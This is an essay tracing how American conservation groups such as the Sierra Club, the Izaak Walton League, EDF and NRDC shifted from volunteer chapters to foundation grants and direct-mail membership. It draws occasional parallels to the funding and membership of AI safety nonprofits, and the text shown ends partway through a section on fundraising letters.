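# How American environmental groups moved from chapters to mailing-list membership, and what it implies for AI safety organizations

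## Conservation clubs with chapters, 1892 to 1960

From the late nineteenth century onward, American hikers, birdwatchers, hunters and anglers formed clubs to protect the places and animals they cared about, and for decades volunteers did most of the work. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the leading national organizations came to depend on professional staff, foundation grants and donors recruited by mail. Scholars still disagree about what the movement lost and whether the loss affected its results. The disagreement now matters to the much younger field of AI safety, whose organizations are nonprofits that work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence through research, policy work or public campaigning. A few philanthropists supply most of their money, and they have almost no mass membership.

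A membership federation is a national association of state and local units, usually called chapters, whose members meet, elect officers and send representatives to higher-level bodies. A checkbook member pays dues or donates, attends no meetings and has little or no say in decisions. A memberless advocacy group has only a staff and a board, and is usually funded by grants or large gifts. Real organizations mix these forms. The Sierra Club, for example, has long had both chapters with volunteer leaders and many people who only send money. A membership total alone is therefore a poor guide to participation, since a group with 50,000 members may have few who do more than send money.

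### Why anyone paid dues

It is not obvious why people join such groups, a problem the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose 10,000 people fish a river, and a campaign to clean it would cost $100,000 and be worth $50 to each of them. If everyone pays $10, everyone comes out $40 ahead. But if the river gets cleaner in proportion to what the campaign spends, one angler's $10 produces $50 of benefit spread over 10,000 people, and he gets back half a cent. He does better to keep his $10 whatever the others do, and if they pay he can fish the cleaner river anyway. If every angler reasons this way, nobody pays, which is known as the free-rider problem. It is much milder in small groups. If four anglers shared a pond and $10 again produced $50 of benefit, the one who paid it would get back $12.50.

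Olson's main remedy for free riding was the selective incentive, a benefit that goes only to those who contribute. He also saw that a large association can gain the advantages of a small one by dividing into local groups, where members notice who has stopped attending.

Conservation clubs had been doing both for decades before Olson wrote. In 1901 William Colby led 96 people on the Sierra Club's first outing, a trip of several weeks to Yosemite Valley and Tuolumne Meadows. The leaders advised campers to read two books on the Sierra beforehand. Friends of John Muir's Birthplace (2020) says that these trips succeeded in recruiting people, and that this proved valuable as development began to threaten the wilderness. From 1893 the club's magazine, the Sierra Club Bulletin, carried reports of excursions, guides to the mountains and scientific papers. The Izaak Walton League, an anglers' association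 that started in Chicago in 1922, attracted members by offering company. The historian Stephen Fox, in *The Upper Mississippi River National Wildlife and Fish Refuge*, considers the promise of being treated like a brother its most powerful recruiting device.

Olson's account explains why a person would pay for a camping trip better than it explains why the same person would write to a senator about a canyon in another state, because the letter is as open to free riding as the river clean-up was. Campfire friendships probably helped motivate people to write, and alarm did too. *Growing the Green Giant* (Coley and Schachle, 2021) traces the Sierra Club's growth since its founding to a series of threats to nature. In annual data from 1960 to 2016, it finds that membership grew with carbon dioxide emissions and under Republican presidents.

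Coley and Schachle also say the club began mass recruitment in 1960. But McCloskey (2016), who became acting executive director in February 1969, recalled that the club had no organized program to solicit members during the 1960s and that most newcomers simply wrote in asking to join. Olson's theory has difficulty explaining why people would join unprompted.

### The federation as the standard form

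Large American associations had settled on a federated structure long before conservationists adopted it. In *A Nation of Organizers*, Skocpol, Ganz and Munson (2000) established this by counting. They were disputing the common view that early American civic life consisted of scattered, small and purely local groups, a view they found in the work of the political scientist Robert Putnam, among others.

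No census of voluntary groups exists, so Theda Skocpol, Marshall Ganz and Ziad Munson compiled their own. They searched directories and histories for every association, apart from churches and political parties, that had ever enrolled at least 1 percent of American adults (or 1 percent of men or women, for single-sex groups). They found 58, of which 46 had reached that size before the 1940s. Of those 46, 34 had local, state and national tiers, with representative government like that of the United States. Only six permanently adopted a structure in which a national center dealt directly with local units.

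A lodge or club typically held regular meetings, following routines that were much the same everywhere. Its members elected officers and paid dues, part of which went to the state and national bodies. Elected officers and representatives attended the state and national conventions that together governed the association. A state usually needed five to twelve chapters before its leaders could apply to the national center for a charter. State leaders got a share of local dues and the credit for growth, which gave them a reason to found more chapters. They also helped existing chapters, appealing for aid when a meeting house burned down, and sometimes forgave a chapter's dues in bad years.

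Skocpol and colleagues quote a car builder named David Royal, who joined the Knights of Pythias, a fraternal order, in Delaware in 1868 and moved to Minneapolis the next spring. He promoted the order among his workmates at the railway shops and soon had 13 names. When he wrote to the order's national head, he received blank forms, instructions and the name of another newcomer, from Indianapolis, who had written with the same idea. In July 1870 the national head came to Minneapolis to set up the lodge. The order had a standard procedure that any member who moved to a new town could use without special talent.

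A list of very large associations includes only successes, so it might make a federated structure look more effective than it was. To guard against this, Skocpol and colleagues checked city directories from around 1910 for 26 cities of all sizes. On average, only 22 percent of the groups listed were specific to their own city or county. The share with wider ties, counting churches and unions, ranged from 63 percent in Boston to 94.5 percent in Rome, Georgia.

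They then followed named groups through four directories between about 1890 and 1920 in eight small cities, and called a group stable if it appeared in three consecutive directories or in the last two. Sixty percent of the chapters of the largest federations were stable, compared with 30 percent of the chapters of smaller federations and 19 percent of unaffiliated local groups. They took this as evidence that support from above kept chapters alive. It is some evidence, but the big gap is between the largest federations and everyone else. The stability rate for chapters of smaller federations was only about eleven percentage points higher than for unaffiliated groups, and part of the largest federations' further advantage may arise because popular associations last longer. Skocpol later based an argument about civic decline after the 1960s on this history.

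### Four clubs

None of the 46 associations was a conservation club. The four best-known clubs took over the federated form to very different degrees.

Of these clubs, the Sierra Club borrowed the least from the fraternal orders' structure. John Muir, a Scottish-born writer and naturalist, founded it in California in 1892, and Coley and Schachle put its first membership at 182. It fought political battles early, including a long and unsuccessful one against a dam in Yosemite National Park, but by its own account it was mostly an outdoor-adventure group for decades. It did not form its first chapter outside California, the Atlantic Chapter, until 1950, according to its timeline. Members voted directly for the national board, without the fraternal orders' pyramid of delegates, and volunteers ran the rest of the organization. As late as 1967, the club's description of itself in its Bulletin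 listed 13 permanent volunteer committees and 21 chapters alongside a staff of 50 (Sierra Club 1967).

The Audubon societies began as state organizations. In the late 1890s their members pledged to hunt birds only for food and not to wear feathers on their hats and coats. A national association followed in 1905, but several state societies, including those of Massachusetts and Connecticut, stayed independent. Local clubs were sociable and fairly studious. The Hartford Bird Study Club in Connecticut, later the Hartford Audubon Society, was founded in 1909 and offered lectures from that year and guided walks from 1911. Its members also advised their senator on protecting migratory birds. The national association's leaders kept to a narrow subject. In 1921 its president, T. Gilbert Pearson, admitted that he knew nothing about a dispute over a park and said he must not let it draw him from "our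 main line."

Fifty-four men, mostly in business and the professions, founded the Izaak Walton League over lunch in Chicago on January 14, 1922. Merritt's *90 Years of Conservation Success* says it began as a "federation of angling clubs." Its leader, Will Dilg, was an advertising man who copied the methods of Rotary and the other service clubs, and in 1923 the League hired the former office manager of Kiwanis as its executive secretary. Organizers formed 52 new chapters in February 1924, 118 in March and 124 in April, and the chapters formed state divisions. Hillegas-Elting's *Izaak Walton League in Oregon* gives 175,000 members in 3,000 chapters by 1928, or about 58 people to a chapter. The League's own *Iconic Ikes Will Dilg* (2022) gives a much higher figure, around 300,000 members by the fifth year, which looks like a legend about the founder.

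Chapters of that size could get things done in their own towns. The one in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, persuaded voters to approve a $600,000 bond for a sewage plant (Izaak Walton League, 2022). The League's great national success was a 300-mile wildlife refuge on the Upper Mississippi, for which Dilg asked Congress for $1.5 million in 1924. The most Congress had ever voted for a wildlife preserve was $40,000. The size of the League's membership helped in that campaign, and its magazine had printed a letter to the president for readers to cut out and mail. But Dilg also worked from a Washington hotel suite, and President Coolidge listened to him, as did Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce and a keen fisherman.

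The League's members governed it on paper, but it is harder to say how far they did in practice. At the 1924 convention, 1,400 delegates reelected Dilg unanimously. That September, Dilg told members that the League had so far spent $252,000, nearly twice its income. Wealthy men on the executive committee helped to keep it going. Political scientists call people who pay for a group's creation or upkeep patrons, and the League's patrons also helped choose its leader. George Scott, the steel-foundry president who was the League's largest donor, worked with a fellow committee member to replace Dilg without telling the chapters about their plan.

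At the convention of April 1926, Dilg's opponents had at least two-thirds of the delegates on most votes, and Dilg lost the presidency. One can read this as representative government working as intended, with delegates removing a founder who had overspent and defied his directors. An observer at the convention called it "the finest piece of machine politics" he had ever seen. Fox thinks the charges against Dilg were probably accurate, and both readings may well be right.

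The National Wildlife Federation came closest to the classic model. Jay Darling, a newspaper cartoonist who had run the federal wildlife agency, wanted to unite the country's hunting, fishing and garden clubs. He told a conference in Washington in February 1936 that there were 36,000 of these clubs and that, to his knowledge, they had never "influenced so much as the election of a dog catcher" (quoted in LittleSis' *National Wildlife Federation*). About 1,500 people attended, including Dust Bowl farmers and Girl Scout leaders, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *What We Want Is ACTION*.

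Darling modeled the National Wildlife Federation on Indiana's system, in which local clubs reported to county associations, which reported to a state body. According to EBSCO's *Darling Founds the National Wildlife Federation*, the delegates agreed that the new federation would become permanent only once the states had federations of their own. The federation passed seven resolutions at its first annual meeting in 1937, one of which led to the Pittman-Robertson Act. The act directs a federal tax on guns and ammunition to state wildlife programs.

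Individual hunters were two or three steps removed from national decisions. They belonged to local clubs, which sent representatives to a state federation, which voted nationally. A report in Utah Digital Newspapers describes a state-level meeting in Salt Lake City, where sportsmen from about 30 associations elected a president and debated an unpopular state board that controlled big-game hunting. They voted to keep the board, with a change of members, until someone could devise a better one. The state federations are still separate organizations. The South Carolina Wildlife Federation (2024), for example, runs its own finances, policies and membership, and votes each year on national resolutions and board seats.

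Even this federation could not support itself on money from its clubs. *75 Years of Conservation* (Wexler, 2011) reports that Darling painted 16 animals for a sheet of conservation stamps in 1938, and that contributions for the stamps helped keep the organization in business. The federation did not finish a year in the black until 1941, and it hired its first full-time executive director in 1949, when it had about 30 state affiliates. The people who sent money for stamps had no vote in the federation, so within two years of its founding it had, in a small way, its first checkbook supporters.

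Membership counts for the four clubs are patchy. The fullest set for the years around 1960 comes from a 1993 history by the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, and UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues* reproduce it. The table combines that set with the earlier counts.

| Club | Founded | 1920s | 1950s | 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | 1892 | 7,000 or fewer | 10,000 (1956); 20,000 (1959) | – |
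| National Audubon Society | 1905 | 7,000 or fewer | – | 41,000 (1962) |
| Izaak Walton League | 1922 | over 100,000 (by 1925); 175,000 (1928) | – | 52,000 (1966) |
| National Wildlife Federation | 1936 | – | – | 271,000 (1966) |

The two Sierra Club figures for the 1950s come from different sources, and a doubling in three years seems too fast, so the later figure may be too high. The National Wildlife Federation's figure of 271,000 dates from after it launched its national magazine in 1962, and probably includes subscribers who belonged to no club. The Izaak Walton League lost about 70 percent of its members between 1928 and 1966, which is too large a drop to be a counting error. Its federated structure did not protect it, since it lost these members while keeping its chapters, state divisions and conventions. No rival with a mailing list had yet emerged to draw them away.

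### Echo Park

The clubs' best-known victory came in the 1950s. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the West, wanted to put a 529-foot dam at Echo Park, inside Dinosaur National Monument in Colorado and Utah. The reservoir would have flooded much of the canyons of the Green and Yampa rivers. Conservationists feared that damming a national monument would set a precedent for damming any national park. They had already lost a fight over a dam at Hetch Hetchy in Yosemite. The states of the upper Colorado basin supported the Echo Park dam because they wanted the stored water and control over it.

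Few Americans had heard of the place. In July 1950 the writer Bernard DeVoto attacked the plan for the dam in the Saturday Evening Post, and Reader's Digest brought the article to a still larger audience. The Sierra Club, which already had experience leading outings, then began taking people there. In 1952 it ran its first rafting trip down the Yampa and the Green as part of the effort to stop the dam, according to the Sierra Club's *A Journey Through Time* (2026).

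The Sierra Club also hired David Brower, a volunteer who had sat on its board since 1941, to run the campaign. The encyclopedia entry *The Sierra Club* describes his methods. The club filmed trips through the canyons and produced a book of photographs and essays, with a chapter by the publisher Alfred Knopf. Brower told a House committee that the Bureau's engineers had got their evaporation figures wrong. The Bureau's case for Echo Park depended partly on those figures, because it had argued that reservoirs elsewhere would lose more water to evaporation. News magazines took up the story. In 1955 the Secretary of the Interior withdrew his department's support for the dam, and the Colorado River Storage Project Act, which President Eisenhower signed in April 1956, left it out.

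The Sierra Club had about 10,000 members that year, and with its allies it had beaten a federal agency and several state governments. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the club's structure. The outings program helped by producing witnesses who could describe the canyons from experience. But the campaign also relied heavily on a paid campaigner, a film, a book, expert testimony and national magazines, and a staff with a good photographer and enough money could have done all of this without chapters. Echo Park was an early trial of the methods that would later make chapters seem dispensable.

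However, the same act authorized a high dam at Glen Canyon, farther down the Colorado, on land that the government had not protected and few conservationists had seen. Brower had accepted a suggestion to make the dam higher, and he later considered the trade his biggest mistake. A club that defends the places its members know will tend to overlook others, and the Sierra Club realized what Glen Canyon contained only when it was too late to save it.

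### How small the clubs were

The conservation clubs were small compared with the largest American associations of the time. When the Sierra Club and the Audubon association each had 7,000 members or fewer, the General Federation of Women's Clubs had 2 million, and Dilg secured its endorsement before he went to Congress for his refuge. Even at its peak, the Izaak Walton League was too small for the list that Skocpol and colleagues drew up, for which it would have needed 1 percent of American men, then roughly 350,000 people. The encyclopedia article *Environmental Movement* puts the combined membership of the conservation organizations at 123,000 in 1960, or about one American in 1,500. That total must leave out the National Wildlife Federation's affiliates, whose members nobody seems to have counted consistently.

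The clubs did not admit everyone on equal terms. Until the 1960s, existing members had to sponsor newcomers to the Sierra Club, and Michael Brune, then its executive director, acknowledged in 2020 that some had screened out applicants of color. Dilg boasted that the Izaak Walton League consisted of "thousands upon thousands of HE MEN." Women did join the League, but Oregon sportsmen's groups were still largely male in 1959, and the Portland chapter drew heavily on officials, professionals and businessmen.

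The great federations also excluded people. Many admitted only one sex, and several of the largest fraternal orders refused Black members while accepting Jewish lodges and lodges that met in foreign languages. But the federations usually brought together people of different occupations and classes, and a few were more open. The Independent Order of Good Templars, a temperance society, had women and Black Americans as members and as elected officers a century before the Echo Park campaign.

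By 1960, conservationists had a few clubs that were active locally, most of them small and fairly well-to-do, and one loose federation of hunters and anglers that already raised part of its money from strangers. The change that began in the 1960s therefore did not replace a mass democratic movement.

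## Foundation grants and the new law and science groups, 1965 to 1980

Small circles of scientists and lawyers founded the most influential new environmental groups of the late 1960s and 1970 without chapters. Two of them, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 1967) and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC, 1970), also had no members at first. They worked mainly by suing, and foundations paid for much of the work.

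### The case against DDT

In 1965 a few scientists on Long Island, New York, were meeting monthly in one another's living rooms to discuss environmental problems. One was the county's spraying of DDT, a long-lasting insecticide, on coastal marshes to kill mosquitoes. Ospreys that ate fish from the marshes were laying eggs that broke in the nest, and their numbers had fallen by 80 to 90 percent. Charles Wurster, a biologist who joined the group that year, told the story in an interview with the Environmental Defense Fund. He had already spent two years getting one New Hampshire town to give up DDT, while hundreds of others kept using it. The Long Island scientists asked him to write to a local newspaper, and on the night his letter appeared, a lawyer named Victor Yannacone telephoned him. In 1966 they took the county's mosquito control commission to court.

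Within weeks a judge issued a temporary injunction against the spraying and kept it in place for a year. The commission had no biologist to answer the scientists' testimony, although its commissioner ate DDT in public to show that it was safe, according to The Washington Post (2023). The judge then dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case, which at that time usually required a financial stake in the outcome. Even so, the county never sprayed DDT again, and New York State banned it in 1971.

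Wurster contrasted the few weeks in court with the ten years that residents had spent writing to editors and their congressman. He probably overstated the difference, because he also said that his side won the case in the newspapers, and readers who had followed the residents' complaints for a decade may have been easier to persuade.

In *Using Courts of Equity to Protect Our Environment* (1967), Yannacone told the National Audubon Society's convention that the real defendant had been DDT. That year he, Wurster and eight others incorporated the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) with no office, staff or bylaws. They later rented rooms above the Stony Brook post office for a staff of three. According to Stony Brook University's *Environmental Defense Fund Archive*, EDF did not begin formally enrolling members until 1970. In its prospectus from about that time, EDF argued that scientific knowledge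 influences policy far more as testimony from a witness stand than in journals or advisory panels.

By then the science had improved. A British researcher had measured peregrine falcon eggshells in museum collections and found that their thickness was steady from 1900 until 1947, when it suddenly fell by 18 percent. DDT had come into worldwide use in 1946. The timing alone did not show that DDT was the cause, but researchers in Maryland then fed captive kestrels as much DDT as wild birds were getting, and the kestrels laid eggs with shells 15 percent thinner than those of birds on clean food.

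In 1969 public interest lawyers petitioned the Department of Agriculture, which then regulated pesticides, to begin canceling DDT's registrations. According to Halpern (1976), in *Public Interest Law*, the department had no procedure for citizens' petitions, and this one ended up on the desk of the Secretary's secretary. He also reports that a federal appeals court ruled that the environmentalists had standing, and later that their evidence obliged the department to start the formal process that could lead to cancellation. Charles Halpern had co-founded the Center for Law and Social Policy, a Washington law group that counted the DDT litigation among its early successes.

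The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had meanwhile taken over pesticide regulation, and it held a seven-month hearing on DDT. The hearing examiner recommended keeping DDT on the market, but William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, overruled him in June 1972 and banned nearly all uses. The appeals court upheld the ban in December 1973. Chapters could have contributed little to these four years of petitions, briefs and testimony. But expert evidence did not settle the matter by itself, since the examiner and Ruckelshaus drew opposite conclusions from the same record.

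### Why lawsuits worked in the 1970s

EDF was suing just as the courts and Congress were making it easier. In 1965 a federal appeals court allowed a citizens' group to challenge a power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and a judge could halt a project until the agency had done so. *The Law and the Environment* (Council on Environmental Quality, 1971) called the next year and a half a period of unprecedented development in environmental law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 went further and let private citizens sue polluters, or sue the government for neglecting a duty the law imposed on it.

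A few lawyers could therefore achieve a great deal. Halpern estimated that the whole public interest bar, including lawyers in consumer and broadcasting cases, never exceeded a few dozen people. Their organizations had imposing names but often consisted of two or three fairly inexperienced lawyers. He thought they won some of their early victories because their opponents were unprepared. Highway builders and oil companies were not used to being challenged, and agencies had not bothered to keep records that would stand up in court.

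The law groups were largely enforcing rights that other people had won. Congress passed these statutes amid widespread public concern, when some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Members were also useful in court. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the Sierra Club could not challenge a planned Disney resort in the Sierra Nevada merely because it cared about the mountains. It had to show that its own members used the area. A group with no members could not have shown this, so EDF and NRDC had both a legal and a financial reason to recruit members, which they later did largely by mail.

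### The Ford Foundation's money and its conditions

NRDC grew out of the dispute over the Storm King power plant. Several New York lawyers who had fought the plant hired John Adams as their first executive director. Separately, a group of law students, most of them at Yale, were planning a public interest law firm. *Natural Resources Defense Council*, in the archival directory SNAC, says the two groups merged at the Ford Foundation's recommendation. Sabin's *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015) calls it a forced merger. NRDC ran like a traditional law firm, with senior attorneys acting as partners, and did not hire scientists until 1973. It had 18,000 members by 1974.

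The Ford Foundation spent $9.2 million on eleven public interest law firms between 1970 and 1974, according to its *Law and Justice* (1974). Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, lists Ford's grants to individual groups. NRDC received $410,000 to start and $2.6 million by 1977. Between 1971 and 1977, EDF received $994,000 and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, a separate organization that litigated for the club and its allies, received $603,000. To raise $410,000 from members paying $10 each, NRDC would have needed 41,000 members at its start, as many as the National Audubon Society had in 1962.

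The Ford Foundation was nervous about these grants. In February 1969 members of Congress questioned its president, McGeorge Bundy, about several other grants, including travel grants to former aides of Robert Kennedy. That spring Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee that writes tax law, wrote to Bundy twice about Ford's reported plan to fund a "novel approach" to environmental law.

Ford responded by appointing a committee of four eminent lawyers to advise it on public interest law. A Ford official, Gordon Harrison, said they helped "tranquilize the doubters." The committee evaluated each group's board and the internal committee that oversaw its litigation. Ford made Halpern's center wait more than a year for a grant, until the center had added establishment lawyers to its board and proved itself with money from smaller foundations. Ford also pressed one of the center's founders,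 Bruce Terris, to give up his post in the local Democratic Party or leave the center. Terris went into private practice before the grant arrived.

Yannacone, who told listeners in his Earth Day speech to "sue the bastards," was the sort of lawyer who worried Ford. Notes from a December 1969 meeting there describe him as someone who "could not be advised, guided or controlled." He left EDF around then and complained that his colleagues had forced him out to please Ford, although Sabin points out that he and his colleagues disagreed about much else.

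Some groups paid for such work in other ways. Marian Wright Edelman, whose law group later became the Children's Defense Fund, disliked Ford's conditions and collected grants from many smaller foundations "so no foundation can cripple us." Ralph Nader's Public Citizen started a litigation group in 1972, funded by individual donations and sales of publications. Ford began phasing out its grants to ten of the law firms in 1979, according to Aron and Hufstedler, so a group that relied on Ford had less than a decade to find other money.

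### What the tax code allowed

The tax code also pushed the new groups toward litigation. Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, so a $1,000 gift costs someone in a 50 percent tax bracket only $500. In return, a charity may not devote a "substantial part" of its activities to lobbying (trying to influence legislation). Other kinds of nonprofit may lobby without limit, but their donors get no deduction and foundations seldom support them.

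The Sierra Club ran into this rule in 1966. On June 9 it published full-page newspaper advertisements against two dams planned for the Grand Canyon and urged readers to write to Washington. The next day the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) warned the club that gifts to it might no longer be deductible, and in December it revoked the club's charitable status. The club kept growing, and in 1968 Congress authorized a water project for the region without either dam. The club's dues were so small that the deduction mattered little to most members. The ruling was more serious for large gifts, and a group that depended on foundation grants could hardly have survived a similar one.

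Lawsuits and research did not count as lobbying, so foundations could pay for them. But for a few weeks in 1970, the IRS put the funding of lawsuits in doubt by refusing NRDC a tax exemption for its legal work and suspending the exemption of public interest law groups generally. NRDC's supporters ran a short, aggressive political campaign in response. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, telegraphed Nixon to ask for a reversal, and in November the IRS backed down. NRDC's young lawyers might have lost if they had been less well connected.

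The fight over the trans-Alaska oil pipeline showed what environmental groups could lose by staying out of Congress. In April 1970 they won an injunction against the pipeline, and an appeals court later ruled that the government's permits broke a law limiting the width of pipeline corridors on public land. The later stages of the case alone took more than 4,000 hours of lawyers' time. The oil companies then went to Congress, where the Senate tied and Vice President Agnew cast the deciding vote for the pipeline. Halpern complained that the companies had lobbied heavily while the ban on lobbying by charities "handcuffed" the environmentalists. The ban can be only part of the explanation, because the Sierra Club had already lost its charitable status and was free to lobby.

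Some organizations got around the rule by splitting in two. Friends of the Earth, for example, lobbied and had an affiliated foundation. In 1976 Congress relaxed the rule by letting charities choose a fixed lobbying allowance, which began at 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spent. By then EDF and NRDC had built their staffs around lawyers and scientists.

### Walker's survey of interest groups

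Most American advocacy groups that were open to the general public started with outside money. In 1980 and 1981, the political scientist Jack Walker sent a postal survey to 913 national associations that had members and took an interest in federal policy, and 564 of them (62 percent) sent usable replies (Walker 1983, *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*). He classed 117 as citizen groups, which anyone could join whatever their occupation. Of the citizen groups that answered the question about start-up funding, 89 percent had received outside money, compared with 34 percent of groups from profit-making industries and professions.

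Walker explained the gap by what each kind of group needs to start. The founders of a trade association usually know one another, can charge their travel to their companies and can manage for years without staff. A citizen group needs staff to find its members among millions of strangers before any dues come in.

Walker compared his results with two older theories. The political scientist David Truman had argued in 1951 that groups form more or less spontaneously when people share a grievance. Olson's free-rider problem cast doubt on that, but it also implied that citizen groups should be rare, yet half of those in the survey had formed after 1960. Selective incentives did not explain their growth. Only about 15 percent offered insurance, and insurance commissions and personal services brought in about 1 percent of their revenue.

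Walker concluded that citizen groups had found money outside their membership. In 1980 they got 36 percent of their revenue from dues and 43 percent from individual gifts, foundations, government and other associations. Groups that started with foundation money tended to keep receiving foundation grants. He argued that the patrons available at any time largely determine how many interest groups exist and what kinds.

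His table of funding sources suggests a narrower conclusion. It gives the percentage of citizen groups that received money from each source when they began.

| Source of start-up money | Founded 1840–1945 (35 groups) | Founded 1946–1980 (79 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual gifts | 66 | 68 |
| Foundations | 17 | 39 |
| Other associations | 6 | 23 |
| Government | 9 | 10 |

Rich individuals were nearly as common among the backers of the older groups as among those of the newer ones, which fits the Izaak Walton League's dependence on its steel-foundry president. Foundations and existing associations became more common as backers, so they may explain some of the boom in citizen groups after 1960. Rich individuals can explain some of it only if they were founding more groups than before.

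The survey also included only groups that still existed in 1980. It cannot show how many started with a patron and failed, or how many found a patron because the public already cared about their cause. Walker gave some of the credit to rising education, cheap mailing and the protests of the 1960s. His evidence is strong that citizen groups seldom start on dues alone, but weaker on whether patrons matter more than public demand, because patrons and the public may have been responding to the same events.

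### Did patrons tame the movement?

The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald had described organizations like these in 1973, in *The Trend of Social Movements in America*. They called them professional movement organizations. Such an organization has full-time leaders and few members, or members only on paper, and gets most of its money from outside the group it claims to speak for. Many of its supporters are "conscience constituents", who give without expecting to benefit themselves. McCarthy and Zald thought most societies contain enough discontent to supply a movement at any time, so the rise of a movement depends more on money, skills and organization. In a 1977 article they added that leaders can sometimes create the grievance too.

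EDF fits the definition well because it acted for wildlife, such as ospreys, that could not fund it. But its founders began as volunteers with a grievance of their own. Ford's grants to EDF started in 1971, four years after its founding and a year after the appeals court recognized its standing to sue. Foundation money made EDF larger and more permanent but did not create it. NRDC is a better example of an organization that a patron helped to create.

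If patrons matter this much, they may also decide what a movement asks for, a worry that now extends to AI safety organizations with only a few large donors. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes law professor Phillip Mechem, who warned in 1958 that "the power to pay means power to control." The experience of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group, in the 1960s seems to support his warning. Its main income came from United Auto Workers grants, and when the union stopped paying because the students had become too extreme, their national staff collapsed almost at once. Sabin makes a milder argument about environmental law. According to a Jotwell review of his article, Ford wanted an "antagonist of government" that would stay within the legal system. Sabin thinks the lawyers' elite approach limited their alliances and the movement's radical potential.

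Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert proposed a different account in 1986, after studying foundation grants to the Black civil rights movement. The grants grew after the protests had begun and went mostly to moderate, professional organizations, a pattern Jenkins and Eckert called channeling. Patrons can shape a movement this way without changing anyone's mind, because the groups they choose grow faster than the rest and come to dominate it. Ford's giving fits this timing. Its grants relating to Black Americans rose from 2.5 percent of its domestic program spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970, after the largest civil rights marches. In 2005 Robert Brulle and Jenkins reached a similar conclusion about environmental grants, which went mainly to professional groups with moderate aims and seldom to grassroots ones.

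Taming and channeling are hard to tell apart from the outside. Walker found that 46 percent of groups with government funding wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21 percent of groups without it, but agencies may have funded groups that already agreed with them. Yannacone's departure looks like taming, if his version is right. The Yale students' case looks more like channeling, because they had planned a law firm, a fairly moderate project, before Ford arranged the merger. Joel Handler and colleagues, whose work the Institute for Research on Poverty summarizes, say that legal reformers in general had accepted gradual change by the end of the 1960s, before most of Ford's money arrived.

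Ford's withdrawal is a rough test of whether it had held groups back, because those groups should have become bolder once it left. EDF, which had begun hiring economists in the 1970s, did not become bolder, and it later worked with McDonald's to replace foam packaging. That points toward channeling, but only weakly, because other funders with similar preferences remained. In 1987 foundations still supplied 40 percent of NRDC's revenue, according to Bridgespan (2007), a nonprofit consultancy.

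## Recruiting members by post, 1970 to 2000

EDF and NRDC needed members, and the older clubs wanted to grow faster than word of mouth allowed. They all turned to direct mail, posting appeals to large rented or exchanged lists of names to recruit and renew donors. *Green machine* (Knudson, 2001), part of a Sacramento Bee investigation, reported that by 2000, 18 of the 20 richest American environmental groups were soliciting millions of people for donations. Most people who answered became checkbook members.

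### How a mailing worked

A group with no members has to recruit from other organizations' lists. Brokers rent out the names of magazine subscribers, catalog customers and donors to other causes, usually for a single use. The list's owner includes a few decoy addresses to detect any second mailing. But the renter can permanently add anyone who replies to its own list. Two groups with lists can also swap names instead of paying the fee. The best prospects are people who have recently mailed a check to a similar cause, so environmental groups mainly wanted one another's donors.

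The group then tests its letter on a sample from each list, often in several versions with different envelopes, opening lines or free gifts. A code on the reply form identifies the version and the list. Some groups also tested issues this way. Jeffrey Gillenkirk, a copywriter who worked for Greenpeace and others, told Knudson that in the 1980s somebody would put up $25,000 or $30,000 to find out whether sea otters or rain forests "would sell." With a response of 1 or 2 percent, he said, "you could create a new program." The Sierra Club tested the California desert as an issue and found that it did not sell.

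Tests need to be large because so few people reply. If 1 percent of a list would respond to a letter, a test of 5,000 copies brings in 50 replies on average. About one time in twelve, chance alone will reduce that to 40 or fewer, and the group will think the true response rate is 0.8 percent or lower. The difference between 1 percent and 0.8 percent can determine whether a mailing makes or loses money. With 60,000 copies, the two rates would produce about 600 and 480 replies, and chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large.

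The standard package contained a letter of several pages, a reply form with suggested donation amounts, and a return envelope. The outer envelope carried a picture or slogan. Many groups added a gift. The Center for Marine Conservation sent a dolphin coloring book, and American Rivers offered a camera for a $12 donation. Gillenkirk said a writer has to hook the reader in the first three paragraphs.

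If the test succeeds, the group mails the remaining names, usually in stages, because response tends to fall as the group moves from its best lists to weaker ones. The Wilderness Society mailed 6.2 million membership appeals in 1999.

Renewal notices start before a membership expires and continue for months afterward. They cost much less per reply than the first appeal because everyone who gets one has paid before. A member who ignores them all may receive a letter like the one John Flicker signed as president of the National Audubon Society. It begins "Dear Former Member" and describes how he shut his office door that morning to think about winning the reader back. He offers a year's membership for $17, 51 percent off, and a free pair of binoculars. The letter emphasizes the magazine and its photographs, and mentions membership in one of more than 500 local chapters well down the page, as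 another free extra.

Finally, the group asks members who have renewed to give more. It sends them special appeals during the year, suggests an amount a little above their last gift, and has staff call or visit the few who might give thousands of dollars or leave a bequest. Much of the profit comes from these large donors. Alfred Runte, a historian who sat on the board of the National Parks Conservation Association in the 1990s, recalled board members saying that a dollar spent on fundraising brought back only a dollar "unless you hit a big donor."

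### A letter about wolves

Defenders of Wildlife built its fundraising around the gray wolf from the mid-1990s. In a letter called "Tragedy in Yellowstone," the group warned that without the reader's help, all the wolf families in Yellowstone and central Idaho would probably be captured and killed. It named the "wealthy American Farm Bureau" as an opponent and dismissed the farm lobby's statements as "pure bunk." It then asked the reader to take one minute to sign and return a petition. This gave people an easy first step before they considered donating, much as online petitions about AI do now.

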